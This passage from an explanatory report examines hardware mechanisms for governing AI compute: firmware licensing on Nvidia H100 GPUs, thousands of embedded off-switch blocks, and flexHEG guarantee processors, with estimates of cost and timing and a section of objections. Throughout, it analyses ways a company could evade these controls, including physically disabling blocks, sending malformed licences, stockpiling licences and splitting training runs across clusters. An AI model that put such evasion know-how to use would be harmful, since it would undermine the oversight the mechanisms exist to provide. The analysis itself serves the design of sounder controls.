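### What current GPUs would have to gain

| Requirement | Purpose | What the H100 has |
|---|---|---|
| The keyholders' public keys, in signed firmware | Recognize a genuine licence | It can check signatures, but has no keyholders' keys |
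| A chip ID that the owner cannot change | Stop one licence from unlocking many chips | Yes, through the identity key in its fuses |
| A record of used licences that the owner cannot reset | Stop reuse | Probably some suitable memory, but the free space is unknown |
| A meter that the owner cannot reset | Make licences run out | Performance counters, which Nvidia designed for debugging |
| A check that no program can skip, and a way to halt | Refuse unlicensed work | No |
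| Rollback protection | Stop a return to firmware without the check | Yes, once the owner has raised the minimum version |
| A signed report of licences used | Reveal stockpiling | No, because its reports cover firmware and settings |

Only Nvidia can sign the H100's firmware, so only Nvidia could add the missing parts, and it could replace the keyholders' public keys in a later release.

The largest gap is in the fifth row. Petrie recommends tying the check to operations that a program must perform often and cannot easily avoid, but the details depend on parts of the chip that Nvidia keeps secret. The closest existing feature is the "GPU-Ready" bit of confidential computing mode, which users can set by hand. The meter also needs work. According to Ansari, the H100's counters already track arithmetic operations, data transfers and power, but software can reach them through firmware interfaces.

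Petrie infers from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has every feature he considers highly important. According to the brief, rollback protection comes from a device called the CEC, which checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start. Such protection needs memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. It is unclear whether the GPU itself has such memory for recording licences. If the record were in a separate component on the board, a skilled technician might be able to replace that component.

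A chip may also run out of space to record the licences it has used. One secure way to count them is to burn a fuse for each, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With 100 spare fuses, weekly licences would last less than two years. Restarts would shorten this, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. Monthly licences would last about eight years, but refusing a new licence might then take a month to have any effect. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to send a request containing a random number each time it starts, and to accept only a licence that answers that request. This needs no permanent record but requires more messages.

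The company could also save up licences and keep working after the keyholders stopped signing. The keyholders could prevent this by issuing licences in small batches and asking for signed evidence that the chip had used the previous batch.

Petrie gave rough estimates of three months for a proof of concept and six months for a more robust version, and estimated that deployment would take up to a year. He expected the work to be simpler than building Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to recognize cryptocurrency mining. But in April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research and development, the category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

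Firmware licensing would remain open to physical attack. Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which recommends similar firmware, says the firmware would reduce the number of working smuggled chips and is not meant to be perfectly secure. That may be enough against smugglers, but the keyholders in the example face a company with its own technicians.

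### Embedded off-switches

If a chip has only one licence check, an attacker needs only one way past it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of small, separate checks into the chip's circuits. Each of these "security blocks" controls a simple part that the chip needs, such as an addition circuit or a switch that sends data left or right.

A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. Each block generates a 128-bit nonce. A processor on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the keyholders through the owner's computers. The keyholders sign a licence for each nonce. The block checks its licence, adds the licensed amount to its allowance and subtracts one for every operation. It stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

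Because every nonce is new, the block needs no record of old licences, so the shortage of fuses no longer matters. The public keys are part of the wiring, so not even Nvidia can replace them with a firmware update. The blocks in the main design also contain no secret for an attacker to steal.

The disadvantage is that nobody can replace a lost or stolen key either. The keyholders could use a threshold signature and redistribute the shares without changing the public key, but former keyholders who had kept enough old shares could still sign together.

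Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only a small part of the chip:

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.005 = 0.5\%$$

The number of blocks makes physical attacks difficult. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, and the company's technicians can disable any one of them without damaging the chip 99% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the probability of disabling all 1,000 is

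$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

If the company tried this on all 20,000 accelerators, it could expect to unlock about one.

The calculation depends on every block being essential. Manufacturers already sell GPUs with some faulty sections switched off, and an attacker might switch off damaged sections in the same way. If the chip could still do useful work with 20 of its 1,000 blocks ruined, the same technicians would succeed on more than 99% of chips. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks control every path through the chip.

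The attempts must also be independent, and a shared flaw would mean that they are not. Suppose the signature check has a design error that makes every block accept a specially malformed licence. The company could send the same malformed licence to all 1,000 blocks without touching the hardware. If $q$ is the probability that the attacker finds such a flaw, $p$ is the chance of disabling one block physically and $n$ is the number of blocks, the probability of unlocking the chip is

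$$q + (1-q)\,p^{n}$$

If $q$ is 5%, the result can never be less than 5%, whether the chip has a thousand blocks or a million.

Petrie's remedy is to mix several kinds of block, so that a flaw in one kind leaves the others working.

| Kind of block | What it relies on | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Public-key signatures and random numbers | A quantum computer could break some signatures, and random number generators are hard to verify |
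| Counter | Public-key signatures and about 2,000 fuse-like bits for five years of daily licences | An attacker might cut off the high voltage needed to set the bits |
| Shared key | A 256-bit secret stored in the chip | An attacker might extract the secret |
| No cryptography | 10,000 secret bits, of which each licence reveals 50 | The secret gradually becomes known |

The last kind works like a large codebook. The block requests 50 randomly chosen bits from the codebook, and a licence must contain them. After about 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know at most half of the codebook's bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess a second, trying all $2^{25}$ combinations would take about a year.

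The two kinds of block that store secrets are less suitable for joint control, because whoever programmed the secrets into the chip could also issue licences for those blocks. That party still could not unlock the blocks that check the keyholders' signatures.

Keyholders could not review each licence individually. Petrie's calculations assume two licences per block per day. With 1,000 blocks on each of the company's 20,000 chips, that is 40 million licences a day, or about 460 a second. Servers would have to sign them automatically, and the keyholders would decide when to switch their servers off. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or workloads to future work.

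Petrie does not give a financial cost or report a test chip. The blocks use standard components but could complicate the chip's physical layout. A new accelerator also takes years to design and manufacture.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Both kinds of licence leave the keyholders with little control over what the company computes. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put a programmable component beside each accelerator to check what it computes. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to get round the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently ruining the device, and that the people in charge be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

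Petrie and Aarne developed the idea in work for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The main parts of their design are a guarantee processor, which checks the accelerator's work against the rules, and a secure enclosure around the hardware. In the strongest version, called the interlock, the guarantee processor has direct access to the path on which data enters and leaves the accelerator, so the keyholders do not have to trust the data the accelerator reports about its own activity. One way to build the interlock is to modify the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to other machines. Firms other than the chip's manufacturer might be able to do this.

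A two-of-three rule for large training runs could then work in four steps:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its accelerator performs for a job.
2. The processors exchange these counts in encrypted, authenticated messages.
3. When the total passes a limit, they ask for a permit for that job with two valid signatures.
4. If no permit arrives, they stop passing the job's data.

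Suppose only jobs above $10^{25}$ operations need a permit, the point at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. If each accelerator performs $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, all 20,000 together reach the limit after $10^{6}$ seconds, or about 12 days. Each accelerator has then done only $5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, so a chip that counted only its own work could not detect that the job had reached the limit.

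The company could try to divide one run into several smaller ones. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar way around limits on cluster size, in which a few compromised chips carry averaged training results between supposedly separate clusters. The company might then have to break only a few enclosures instead of 20,000.

The keyholders would sign both the permits and any changes to the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need different approvers. For example, two of the three keyholders might be able to lower the limit, while all three would have to agree to replace a keyholder.

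Petrie and Aarne do not estimate the price of a flexHEG system, but they guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong high-level support. On the company's \$600 million of accelerators, that would be \$6 million to \$12 million, \$30 million and \$120 million respectively. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much a chip slows down when all its traffic goes through another processor.

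Petrie and Aarne want the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimate that building it into accelerators would take much longer. They allow 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the older chips would stop being useful for the most advanced AI between late 2030 and late 2034.

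Adding a guarantee processor to existing accelerators would be faster, though an attacker could detach it more easily. One option is a device in a spare slot that reads the GPU's memory. Confidential computing mode currently blocks such access, so a customer could not use the device and the mode together unless Nvidia changed the mode.

Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside, which may help with monitoring but is far from an interlock. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) still described enforcement proposals as mostly policy ideas without designs that engineers could build, and proposed circuits that limit a chip's AI performance only when needed.

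Ansari compares the single guarantee processor with thousands of off-switches embedded across the chip. The processor is easier to enclose, but a successful attack on it defeats the whole system. The off-switches provide redundancy, but they are too spread out for a single barrier to protect them. Ansari suggests using the performance counters in existing chips for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, and enclosed processors where the regulator needs more assurance.

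### Objections and replies

Nvidia argues that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers. CNAS replies that it does not support remote shutdown at will, and that offline licensing does not imply it. A hacker would have no "off" command to send, because a chip stops only when its licence runs out.

That reply is weaker for short licences. If the company's licences last a week, any two keyholders can stop all 20,000 accelerators within a week by declining to sign. A hacker who destroyed the signing keys could do the same, and if the public keys were wired into the chips, the damage would be permanent. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

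The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s, is a precedent for the danger of abuse by keyholders. It had a built-in way for officials to read private data, and CNAS presents it as an example to avoid. A licence check does not need access to the customer's data, but embedded off-switches would have to send about 10 kilobytes of nonces out of the chip. Petrie acknowledges that owners of isolated data centres might worry that other data could leave the same way.

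The power to refuse licences can also be abused. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies licensed chips to the control of AI agents, points out that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. It suggests dividing the key among representatives of the people affected. Under a two-of-three rule, the regulator and the international body could still refuse every licence to a company they disliked, even if the auditor objected.

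Outages would affect bystanders as well. If the hospital rents some of the company's accelerators, refusing a licence to stop the company's training run would also stop the hospital's work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* calls a full shutdown too drastic for this reason. Slowing the chip would do less harm, and a guarantee processor could stop only the unapproved job. For ordinary network failures, Petrie recommends licences that last several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

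Enclosures that destroy a chip when they detect tampering would sometimes destroy one by mistake. If this happened to one chip in a thousand each year, the company would lose 20 accelerators, about one every 18 days. Replacing them would cost \$600,000, and each failure could interrupt a training run.

Manufacturers may fear that locks would hurt their sales, especially after the reaction to Intel On Demand. CNAS proposes that the US government reward makers of secure chips by exempting them from new export restrictions. Petrie likewise expects licensing to open markets that export controls would otherwise close. This could persuade a manufacturer to put locks on exported chips, but it gives an American company that trains its models in the United States no reason to buy locked chips, since the company can already buy unlocked ones.

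None of these designs would automatically apply to accelerators already in use. Firmware licensing could be added to them through an update, and Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install it or make future chip purchases conditional on doing so. An owner who planned to buy no more chips could ignore the second measure. O'Gara and colleagues warn that every year of delay adds to the stock of chips without any such mechanism.

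Old chips would soon make up a small part of total computing power if recent growth continued. Petrie cites a finding by the research institute Epoch AI that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. At that rate, the chips in use today would provide at most one-sixteenth of the total after 40 months. But they would be no slower than before, and the company's 20,000 unlocked accelerators could still perform $10^{25}$ operations in 12 days.
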